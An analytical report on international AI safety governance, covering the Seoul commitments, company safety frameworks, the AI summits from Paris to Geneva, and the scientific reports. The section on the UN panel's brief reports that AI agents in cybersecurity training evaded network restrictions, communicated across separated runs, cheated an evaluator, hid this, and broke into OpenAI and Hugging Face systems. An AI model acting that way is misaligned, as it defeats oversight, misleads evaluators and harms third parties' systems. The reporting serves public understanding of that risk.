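In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists which signatories had published a framework.

| Headquarters | Published a framework for severe risks | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
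| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral AI |

IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a policy for AI on its devices, but METR counts neither. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that a civil society group judged the original 16 companies soon after the deadline and found that six had fully met the commitments, four had met them in part and six had fallen short. This is consistent with METR's list, which counts ten of the original 16 as having published policies. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

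China's government agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and three Chinese companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Zhipu AI at the Seoul summit and the other two later. None of the three companies published the document it had promised.

### What the published policies commit companies to do

A company can meet the deadline with a vague document. To measure how much companies promise in the 12 published frameworks, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each one against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Two researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion, and two others reviewed the scores.

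Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. Any company could have scored 54% by copying the best practice among its peers on every criterion. The widest gap was in governance, where AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that older industries have long had.

Several of the findings bear on the Seoul clauses. Every company scored below 25% on defining an acceptable level of risk in terms that an outsider could verify, because most relied on words such as "severe". Most frameworks said that the company "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and left the final decision to executives. The companies did better at setting out who decides on a release and by what procedure, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. All 12 scored zero on whether they promised to let external evaluators write their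 reports without interference.

These scores call for some caution because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and no AI company has had the decades of practice that airlines have had. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Most importantly, the scores measure written policies, and a company may be more or less careful than its policy. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. Grok 4 scored above the thresholds for cyber tests in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

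Outside reviews could show which companies keep their commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that customers, governments and rival developers often cannot tell whether a company follows its own policy, and that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission reviews. Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that the company held the required meetings without judging whether the resulting decisions were safe.

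*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used companies' disclosures about their conduct to score 16 of them on an earlier set of pledges, which the Biden administration had obtained from 2023 onwards. They averaged 53% overall, but only 17% on securing model weights. Companies have good reason to keep security arrangements secret, so the second figure may understate what they do, and the public can learn little about whether they are keeping that pledge.

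### Weaker promises, and Anthropic's pledge to pause

Stelling and Murray's team were able to compare two companies' safety frameworks before and after revision. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with an option to show them documents. Google DeepMind's third version dropped a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and replaced the names of its three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". It also allowed the company to justify a release by pointing out that rival models were already nearly as risky. The team found no clear justification for these changes. If the companies gave none, they fell short of their Seoul promise to give reasons, whatever the merits of the new texts.

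Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised that the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, explaining its reasons at length, and removed the promise to pause on its own. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The previous version already contained a milder exception, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor's model lacked them, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

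The argument for such exceptions is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, has made a similar point about fixed thresholds. But when each company measures its risk against what the others are doing, a company that lowers its standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

The rewrite is hard to reconcile with clause IV, which has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic could reply that the commitments let signatories revise their approach and define thresholds by "other relevant risk factors", which might include what competitors have released. If that reading is right, the promise not to develop or deploy holds only while a company thinks it can keep the promise and stay competitive. Companies are most likely to want an exception when competition is fierce,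 which is also when the promise would be most useful.

In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that, according to expert reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The reviewers were grading nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+ overall. The best grade for safety frameworks was B-, and two companies failed. On existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity, six companies failed and none did better than D+. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades depend on its panel's judgement, but its ranking of the top two companies matches SaferAI's.

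By then two jurisdictions had begun to turn the frameworks, first promised at a summit, into legal duties. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each breach, although it remains unclear what would count as a breach. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their framework to the EU's AI Office. Fining companies for breaking their own policies gives them a reason to promise less, which might partly explain why the frameworks use the word "may" so often.

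### The safety institutes and access to models

Britain's AI Safety Institute, launched at Bletchley, was meant to be an independent check on AI developers. Its first milestone was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. But according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in late April that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet provided access for it. When the magazine asked the British government whether it would make access compulsory, officials replied that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves.

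The institute could still test models that were already on the market. Shortly before the Seoul summit, it published results for five of these models without naming them. The models could not complete longer, more complex tasks without human supervision, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. Withholding the names may have helped keep the companies' goodwill, but it prevented customers and other governments from acting on the findings.

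Access improved later that year. Government scientists at the British institute and its new American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the institutes published joint reports in November and December 2024. The tests took place because the two companies agreed to them, and neither institute had the power to delay a release.

At Seoul the ten countries and the EU had also agreed to link such institutes in an international network, so that government scientists could develop common methods and compare results. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member. Germany and Italy, which had joined the Seoul agreement, did not have separate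 seats, and China was not a member.

Governments then began to drop the word "safety" from the institutes' names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and shifted its emphasis towards crime and national security. In June the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fairly describes what the members can do together, which is to work out how to test a model and whether two laboratories get the same result.

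The network has no power to obtain a model. Each member depends on its national law or on an agreement with the developer, and most have only an agreement. The EU is the main exception, because its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and to fine a company that refuses. Kenya has neither such a law nor a frontier developer on its territory. It might receive other countries' test results under the Bletchley testing statement, if the governments that hold them decide that sharing is safe.

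## Paris and New Delhi, 2025–2026: wider attendance and the charge of corporate dominance

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but France and India invited most of the world to their summits. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris in February 2025, and a year later India opened its New Delhi summit to the general public. Both hosts also widened the agenda beyond the dangers of frontier models to investment, jobs, public services and poorer countries' access to AI. Campaigners and academics complained that the newcomers still had little say in the results.

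### Paris: a broader agenda and two refusals

President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French organisers chose five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, which had been the main subject at Bletchley, came under trust in AI.

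France prepared its summit more openly than Britain had. Its steering committee included people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and working groups met in the months beforehand. More than 10,000 citizens took part in a consultation, alongside experts and civil society groups, and webinars kept those groups informed about the planning. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, an article on the OECD's AI website, forecast a month before the summit that a third of the participants would come from civil society.

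*Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar, 2026), however, records the criticism that France invited very few civil society and academic organisations to the official event, and fewer still from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Neither source gives a count. Both may be right, because a group could take part in one of the many side events without attending the official one.

The largest announcements in Paris were about funding. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and a group of governments, foundations and companies put an initial $400 million into Current AI, a new body to support AI in the public interest. Little of the programme dealt with safety, although the companies' safety frameworks were due that week under the Seoul commitments. The critics included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who called the summit a missed opportunity.

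About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, endorsed a final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. The United States objected more broadly to regulation. Vice-President JD Vance said at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that the Trump administration would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

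Britain wanted the statement to say more about security, while the United States wanted less regulation of any kind. Inviting more participants could not resolve that disagreement. The statement went ahead without the United States, whose government has legal authority over most frontier developers.

### New Delhi: 600,000 visitors and a declaration

India started consulting in June 2025 with online meetings on the themes and outcomes of its summit, according to the Indian government's summit website. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how India then set up working groups and expert groups, and gave official status to preparatory events that other organisations ran. NE Herald reported that more than 1,300 such events were proposed and over 500 of them took place before the summit opened.

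The New Delhi summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026. About 600,000 people attended in person, along with delegations from more than 100 countries and 20 international organisations, according to NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a blog post from the government's digital services agency. The summit had more than 500 sessions, and the government planned an exhibition with over 300 exhibitors from 30 countries, according to PIB's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an official briefing published in January. CIOL reported that delegates and journalists complained of long queues and unclear security instructions. Modi, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and President Guy Parmelin of Switzerland took part in the leaders' sessions, and heads of the large American AI companies joined Modi on stage.

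Investment was again the most prominent result. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country had secured pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure, according to NewsX.

AI companies also made promises that were much less demanding than those they had made in Seoul. Several frontier developers and Indian AI firms promised to share anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also promised to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Neither promise deals with dangerous abilities, though better testing in Hindi or Swahili could still matter for safety, since safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages.

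The New Delhi declaration's seven pillars cover topics such as skills, access to AI resources, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency and science. The declaration mentions several international initiatives, including a Trusted AI Commons, all voluntary and non-binding, as EnterpriseAM reported.

Published counts of the New Delhi Declaration's supporters differ. When the summit closed, Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. A few days later the number had risen to 89 countries and the EU, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) then counted 91 countries and international organisations in total. The two later figures agree if the remaining supporter is the International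 Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* lists as a supporter. The common figure of "more than 90 countries", which Hickok and colleagues also use, is therefore slightly too high.

| Summit text | Supporters | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at the time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
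| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and, apparently, one UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) names the United States, China and Britain among the supporters of the New Delhi declaration. Iran, Ukraine and Myanmar also endorsed it. Governments with such different politics could all accept the declaration partly because it asked so little of them. Hickok and colleagues object that it does not address human rights or provide a way to track whether anyone keeps its voluntary commitments. They also observe that the White House and American AI companies increasingly use the language of democracy and sovereignty to promote American products over Chinese ones. If so, the United States could easily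 support a declaration about sovereignty and access to AI.

### Attendance without influence

Elonnai Hickok and Jason Pielemeier work at the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups, academics and others. Shashank Mohan and Jhalak Kakkar work at the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. In March 2026 the four argued that the summits suffered from a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly asked civil society to speak on panels but kept it out of setting agendas and making decisions. They said academics were in much the same position, and likened the summits to trade shows.

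Their most concrete evidence is that the organisers did not let civil society in on the day of Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended. Access to the main summit in Paris was also restricted. Hickok and colleagues point out that India had granted civil society its place without negotiation, so it could withdraw that place on the day that mattered most. They add that the lasting image of the summit was of Modi holding hands with company heads, all of them men and most from large American firms.

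They trace the problem to the way the series works:

- No permanent body runs it, and hosts emerge late. Switzerland became the confirmed host for 2027 only during the New Delhi summit, so groups with small budgets cannot plan their travel or their arguments far ahead.
- No procedure exists for collecting what outsiders submit, summarising it and showing negotiators' response.
- Nobody checks at one summit what became of the promises from the last.

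Other people who were there can confirm or deny the exclusion on the leaders' day, but the claim about the texts is harder to assess. Hickok and colleagues show that outsiders had no assured route into the declaration, but not that they had no effect on it, because the paper doesn't name a proposal that negotiators rejected or compare drafts. They also credit researchers and civil society with helping to bring equity, sovereignty and inclusion into the discussions, and some of those ideas reached the declaration. Their organisations run programmes to widen participation, which gives them expertise but also an interest in the answer. However, their account is consistent with Natorski's finding that states consulted outsiders widely but kept the power to decide.

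His finding also complicates the idea that companies dominated the summits. Company heads spoke on stage, appeared in the photographs and met privately with leaders, all of which gave them opportunities to persuade, but nobody has shown that a company wrote any part of the Paris or New Delhi texts. On the available evidence, governments controlled the wording and gave business much better access than they gave anyone else.

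### How many academics were in New Delhi?

Nadesalingam wrote in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* that around 150 academics attended the New Delhi summit, heavily outnumbered by many hundreds of people from industry. The article is an opinion piece by an associate professor who works on AI adoption, and it gives no source for the figure.

Official figures do not show how many academics attended the New Delhi summit, because they do not count them separately. The organisers' total of 600,000 has no breakdown by occupation. Two weeks before the summit, News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit Registers Over 35,000 Participants* (2026) forecast over 40 chief executives and about 500 "prominent figures", a group that mixes researchers with innovators and chief technology officers. Another notice, *Over 20 Heads of State, 60 Ministers, and 500 Global AI Leaders*, on the website Hindu Dayashankar,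 puts academics in the same group of 500 as company founders, executives and philanthropic organisations.

If Nadesalingam was counting every academic who came, his number is almost certainly too low. It would mean one academic for every 4,000 visitors, at an event open to anyone. Hickok and colleagues' side event alone drew more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. The figure might be right for academics invited to the main programme, but he doesn't say that he counted only them.

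Nadesalingam's claim about industry is more plausible. His better argument for it is that Modi held a separate round table with chief executives, while university researchers got no equivalent meeting. Attendance is weaker evidence. The government expected more than 500 start-ups in a showcase, and if each sent one person they would outnumber 150 academics by more than three to one. But most of those people came to show products, and a founder at an exhibition stand had no more influence over the declaration than a professor in the audience.

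### The case for how the hosts did it

A host could defend the prominence of companies on the practical grounds that they know how frontier models work, will have to carry out most of what a summit recommends, and have the money that many governments want. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) expect that including the major companies would give discussions more technical depth and make the companies more willing to act on the results. They warn that leaving companies out could reduce a summit's practical effect.

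These are good reasons to include companies, and they do not require excluding anyone else. An executive who knows what a model can do may also have commercial reasons to play down its faults, and independent researchers are among the people best placed to question what the executive says. A host that wanted to make the most of the companies' knowledge would put both groups in the same session.

The growth in the number of countries is a stronger part of the defence. The Pioneer reported that about 118 countries took part in New Delhi. More than three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration as originally agreed to the Bletchley one. This improves input legitimacy, although countries that endorse a text may not have helped draft it. The total also includes undemocratic governments such as Iran's, whose consent counts for little in Buchanan and Keohane's view.

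A broad agenda also suits many of the countries that joined. A government whose hospitals and schools have no access to good AI tools may reasonably care more about computing power, skills and local languages than about a model that escapes human control. EnterpriseAM argued that New Delhi's focus on access to computing gave poorer countries a way to build their own technology and depend less on American products. But the benefits so far are uneven. The $250 billion in pledges was for infrastructure in India, and the declaration does not oblige anyone to build data centres in other countries, such as Malawi. Hickok and colleagues warn that countries without real autonomy may end up renting models from the large technology companies.

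A broader agenda also leaves less attention for frontier safety. Lele and Pradhan (2026), in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, report the view that the Seoul summit had already lost some of Bletchley's focus when it added innovation and inclusion. Paris and New Delhi broadened the agenda much further. Each host also had its own reasons for its choice of subject. Lele and Pradhan, who work at a defence research institute in New Delhi, recommended both fair participation and results that served India's strategic interests.

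### A proposal for two tracks

Velasco and colleagues tried to keep both the breadth and the original focus. Their paper came out on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors include Bengio, Snidal, Chinese scholars and two employees of Google DeepMind. It draws on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits and notes that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

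They observe that the G7, the OECD and the UN all discuss AI, but that no forum other than the summits concentrates on the most capable systems. They want the summits to keep those systems as their main subject. They argue that if the agenda spreads to disinformation or culture in general, the companies attending will no longer be mainly frontier developers, and the series may get caught up in older disputes such as how to regulate social media.

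They propose splitting each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would be for negotiations on the governance of advanced AI, including risks that cross borders and differences between national rules. Track 2 would include many more countries and groups and focus on how AI can serve the public interest. Political declarations would come mainly from Track 1.

Countries would qualify for Track 1 on criteria that members review periodically. The suggested criteria are AI capabilities, legal authority over frontier developers, concentration of experts and existing or planned regulation. Velasco and colleagues give a possible list of 15 countries and the EU. It includes all the governments from the smaller group at Bletchley and Seoul, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Leading AI companies would also take part, as observers if only states could be members.

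The proposal covers the running of the series as well:

- **Hosts.** Hosting would rotate between regions. Track 1 countries in the region would bid, and the Track 1 members would choose among them two years ahead.
- **Agenda.** The previous, current and next hosts, a group known as a troika, would work from a shared plan for several years. A Track 1 committee would decide the agenda for advanced AI, and the host would set the agenda for Track 2.
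- **Staff.** A small core team would stay in place from one summit to the next, and each host would add its own people. Velasco and colleagues think a full secretariat would cost more and might make governments less willing to take part.
- **Meetings.** The annual summit would continue, with smaller meetings of ministers and technical experts in between to check progress on earlier promises.

This would answer several of Hickok and colleagues' complaints. Groups would know the host and the main subjects well in advance, and someone would be responsible for keeping records and following up on commitments. Bringing China into the core group would also correct a weakness of the Bletchley testing statement and the Seoul Declaration, which left out the country with the most frontier developers after the United States.

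The two proposals conflict on participation. Hickok and colleagues want "mingled tracks", where governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. Velasco and colleagues would put governments and companies in the track that makes the important decisions, with no defined place for civil society. The list of states that Velasco and colleagues suggest has no African or Latin American member, even though Kenya belongs to the international network of safety institutes. A country would qualify mainly by having AI expertise, companies or rules, and exposure to the risks would not be enough.

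Velasco and colleagues accept that a selective group would be seen as less legitimate. They think it could reach agreements that a universal meeting could not, and that poorer countries already have a voice on wider AI questions in other global institutions. The point about other institutions is weaker for frontier AI, because they say no other forum specialises in it. Calling the companies observers would not determine how much influence they had, as the United States' role as an observer in the Council of Europe's negotiations showed.

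### What Switzerland has adopted for 2027

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit, titled "Bridging Innovation and Trust", in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an outline from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities, which are using AI to bring prosperity to all and ensuring that its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work.

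| Proposal by Velasco and colleagues | Swiss plans announced by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI as the core subject | Not adopted; the two priorities cover AI in general |
| Separate tracks | None announced |
| Criteria for a core group of states | None announced; Switzerland will invite mainly ministers responsible for AI |
| Observer status for companies if only states are members | No formal status announced for companies, academics or civil society, although all will attend |
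| Core staff who stay for several summits | None announced; Gianotti's appointment is for the Geneva summit |
| Cooperation among successive hosts | Partly adopted; Switzerland prepared with India and expects to work with the United Arab Emirates |
| Meetings between summits | Partly adopted, as open consultations called "Road to Geneva" |
| Regular contact with the UN | Partly adopted; the summit will take place back-to-back with a UN agency's AI conference |

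Cooperation between hosts comes closest to the proposed troika. The Swiss Federal Council's January 2026 press release, *AI Summit 2027*, mentions close collaboration with India. According to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, Parmelin said in New Delhi that Switzerland looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028. Hickok and colleagues wrote a month later that the Emirates' role was still unconfirmed. Either way, the countries made these arrangements among themselves, without a vote by any group of members.

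Swiss organisations have told the government what they want from the process. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises an April round table, which two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate, and 52 substantive written submissions. Contributors repeatedly asked for openness about how the organisers set the agenda, choose participants and use submissions. They also wanted a few practical products, such as templates for auditing AI systems, and a credible way to follow them up. The contributors were not a representative sample, but their requests closely match those of Hickok and colleagues.

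"Road to Geneva" partly meets this demand, because governments, businesses, researchers and civil society can join the consultations. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports that Minister Albert Rösti also said Switzerland wants to strengthen AI governance through stable processes for international dialogue. The government has not announced how it will choose participants or show what became of their submissions. Paris and New Delhi also held wide consultations, and critics objected mainly to what happened afterwards.

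According to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026), officials said the summit would highlight international law and fundamental rights, which Hickok and colleagues had found missing in New Delhi. In September, however, Federal Councillor Albert Rösti said the most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel 2027* (2026).

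Private funding could also weaken the organisers' independence. The main event of the Geneva summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government is seeking private contributions. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) promises that sponsors will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. That is a clearer safeguard than a general welcome to all stakeholders, but outsiders could better judge whether it works if the government published who paid, how much and whom the sponsors met.

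Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that Switzerland, to save money, will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government at the 2027 Geneva summit. Ministers may have more time for detail, and there will be less of the ceremony that kept civil society out in New Delhi. But Velasco and colleagues credit the presence of national leaders with pushing companies and governments to make commitments at the earlier summits. Members of every group in the Swiss lower house have asked for a more ambitious summit. According to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*, they want extreme risks at the centre of the discussions and results that others can verify.

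## The role of scientists: from the Bletchley report to the UN scientific panel

Academics at the summits could speak on panels and answer consultations, but diplomats wrote the declarations. Researchers have had much more control over the documents that summarise the evidence. At Bletchley, governments backed an international scientific report on advanced AI, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts. Scientists make the final decision on what goes into the report and the panel's publications, on the condition that they do not tell governments what to do.

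### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report and chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and has often warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, and the first full report in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* dates the second full report to 3 February 2026, 13 days before the New Delhi summit opened.

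As chair, Bengio has a great deal of power over the text. The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* give him the final decision on who writes it. The secretariat, which has staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, advises him on the choice.

According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 wrote the chapters of the second edition and showed early drafts to outside specialists. The team then sent a combined draft to advisers whom governments had nominated, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". Bengio and the writers jointly had full discretion over the content, and Bengio took ultimate responsibility for it.

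Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated members, as well as the EU, the OECD and the UN. Some nominees are academics and others are officials, such as Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer. Panel members could give only technical feedback, so no government could strike out a sentence. The UK government expects members to promote the findings in their own countries. The nominating countries include China but not the United States, although researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other American universities helped to write the report.

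Companies can comment on the draft too. The 18 industry reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. About 30 civil society organisations also reviewed it. A company could correct a mistake or argue for milder wording, but it had no veto.

Bengio and colleagues describe ways to manage the risks but make no specific policy recommendations. The rule against recommendations probably makes it easier for people from rival countries to work on the same text, since no nominee has to endorse a policy that their own government opposes. But a minister who reads about safeguards for dangerous models will not learn which ones the scientists would make compulsory.

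The British procedures require the writers to say where and why experts disagree. The writers should work towards consensus but may note any remaining dissent. Contributors to the 2026 edition did disagree. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects it to change society gradually, as electricity did.

Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that AI progress would slow or level off by 2030, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems sped up AI research. They used forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to show the range. They also separated documented harms from uncertain but potentially severe risks. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government that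 supported the work. The report is a fair account of a divided field, but the three possible futures call for quite different policies, and it leaves governments to decide which one to prepare for.

The second edition is also narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, partly because the UN was setting up a panel with a wider remit.

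### How the UN chose its 40 experts

UN member states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. It established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which the panel presents its annual report. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and must not cover military AI. The panel can also publish thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary.

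The UN panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments. The resolution asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to hold an open call and recommend 40 people. He had to weigh expertise and the balance of regions and sexes, and give due consideration to states' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

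More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN scientific panel on AI. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The United States, China and Germany each have two members.

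The United States then asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, Euronews (2026) reported. She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the selection had not been transparent. Her objection about authority is weak, because the panel cannot regulate anything or even recommend a rule. Her complaint about selection is stronger, because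 Guterres had published criteria and named the reviewing bodies, but neither explains why the successful candidates, one in 65, were chosen.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said the expert had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank, which raised a possible conflict of interest.

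The rules on such conflicts became stricter during the negotiations. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to declare their interests. The final resolution requires them to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so after their appointment. It does not require anyone to publish the declarations, nor does it specify when a member with a conflict should stay out of a discussion.

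The resolution also requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report covering subjects from health and jobs to human rights and loss of control. The members described it as a "broad consensus" and said nobody had to endorse every point.

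### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It covered AI agents, systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little or no human supervision. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

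Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred in a real system. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. It presented methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, without recommending any.

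The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was less restrained. It says the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling" and quotes one member, Qinghua Lu, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The panel is barred from prescribing policy, but these statements seem to hint strongly at it.

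In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the brief treated a company's failings as a puzzle about machines. They think the agents did what anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced limits. They want to hold developers liable under existing law, and they dislike that the brief applies words such as "willingly" to software.

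The objection is only partly fair. In its release, the panel calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and the brief discusses liability, including how hard it may be to prove what caused a loss. But the release treats the agents' adoption of their own goals as the more serious concern. The emphasis matters because the two concerns call for different remedies. If training methods are at fault, the field needs better research, and if a company was careless, it should have to pay. Evidence about what the agents did can support both conclusions.

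On the day of the release, Guterres wrote on X that he encouraged "external experts, including from frontier AI labs & safety institutes" to engage with the panel, Asianet Newsable reported. The resolution already allowed members to consult outside experts informally. His invitation does not give companies a seat or a say over the text, or require them to provide data. Bengio spoke at a Security Council meeting two days later, but the panel has no part in the Council's decisions.

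### What government approval buys, and what it costs

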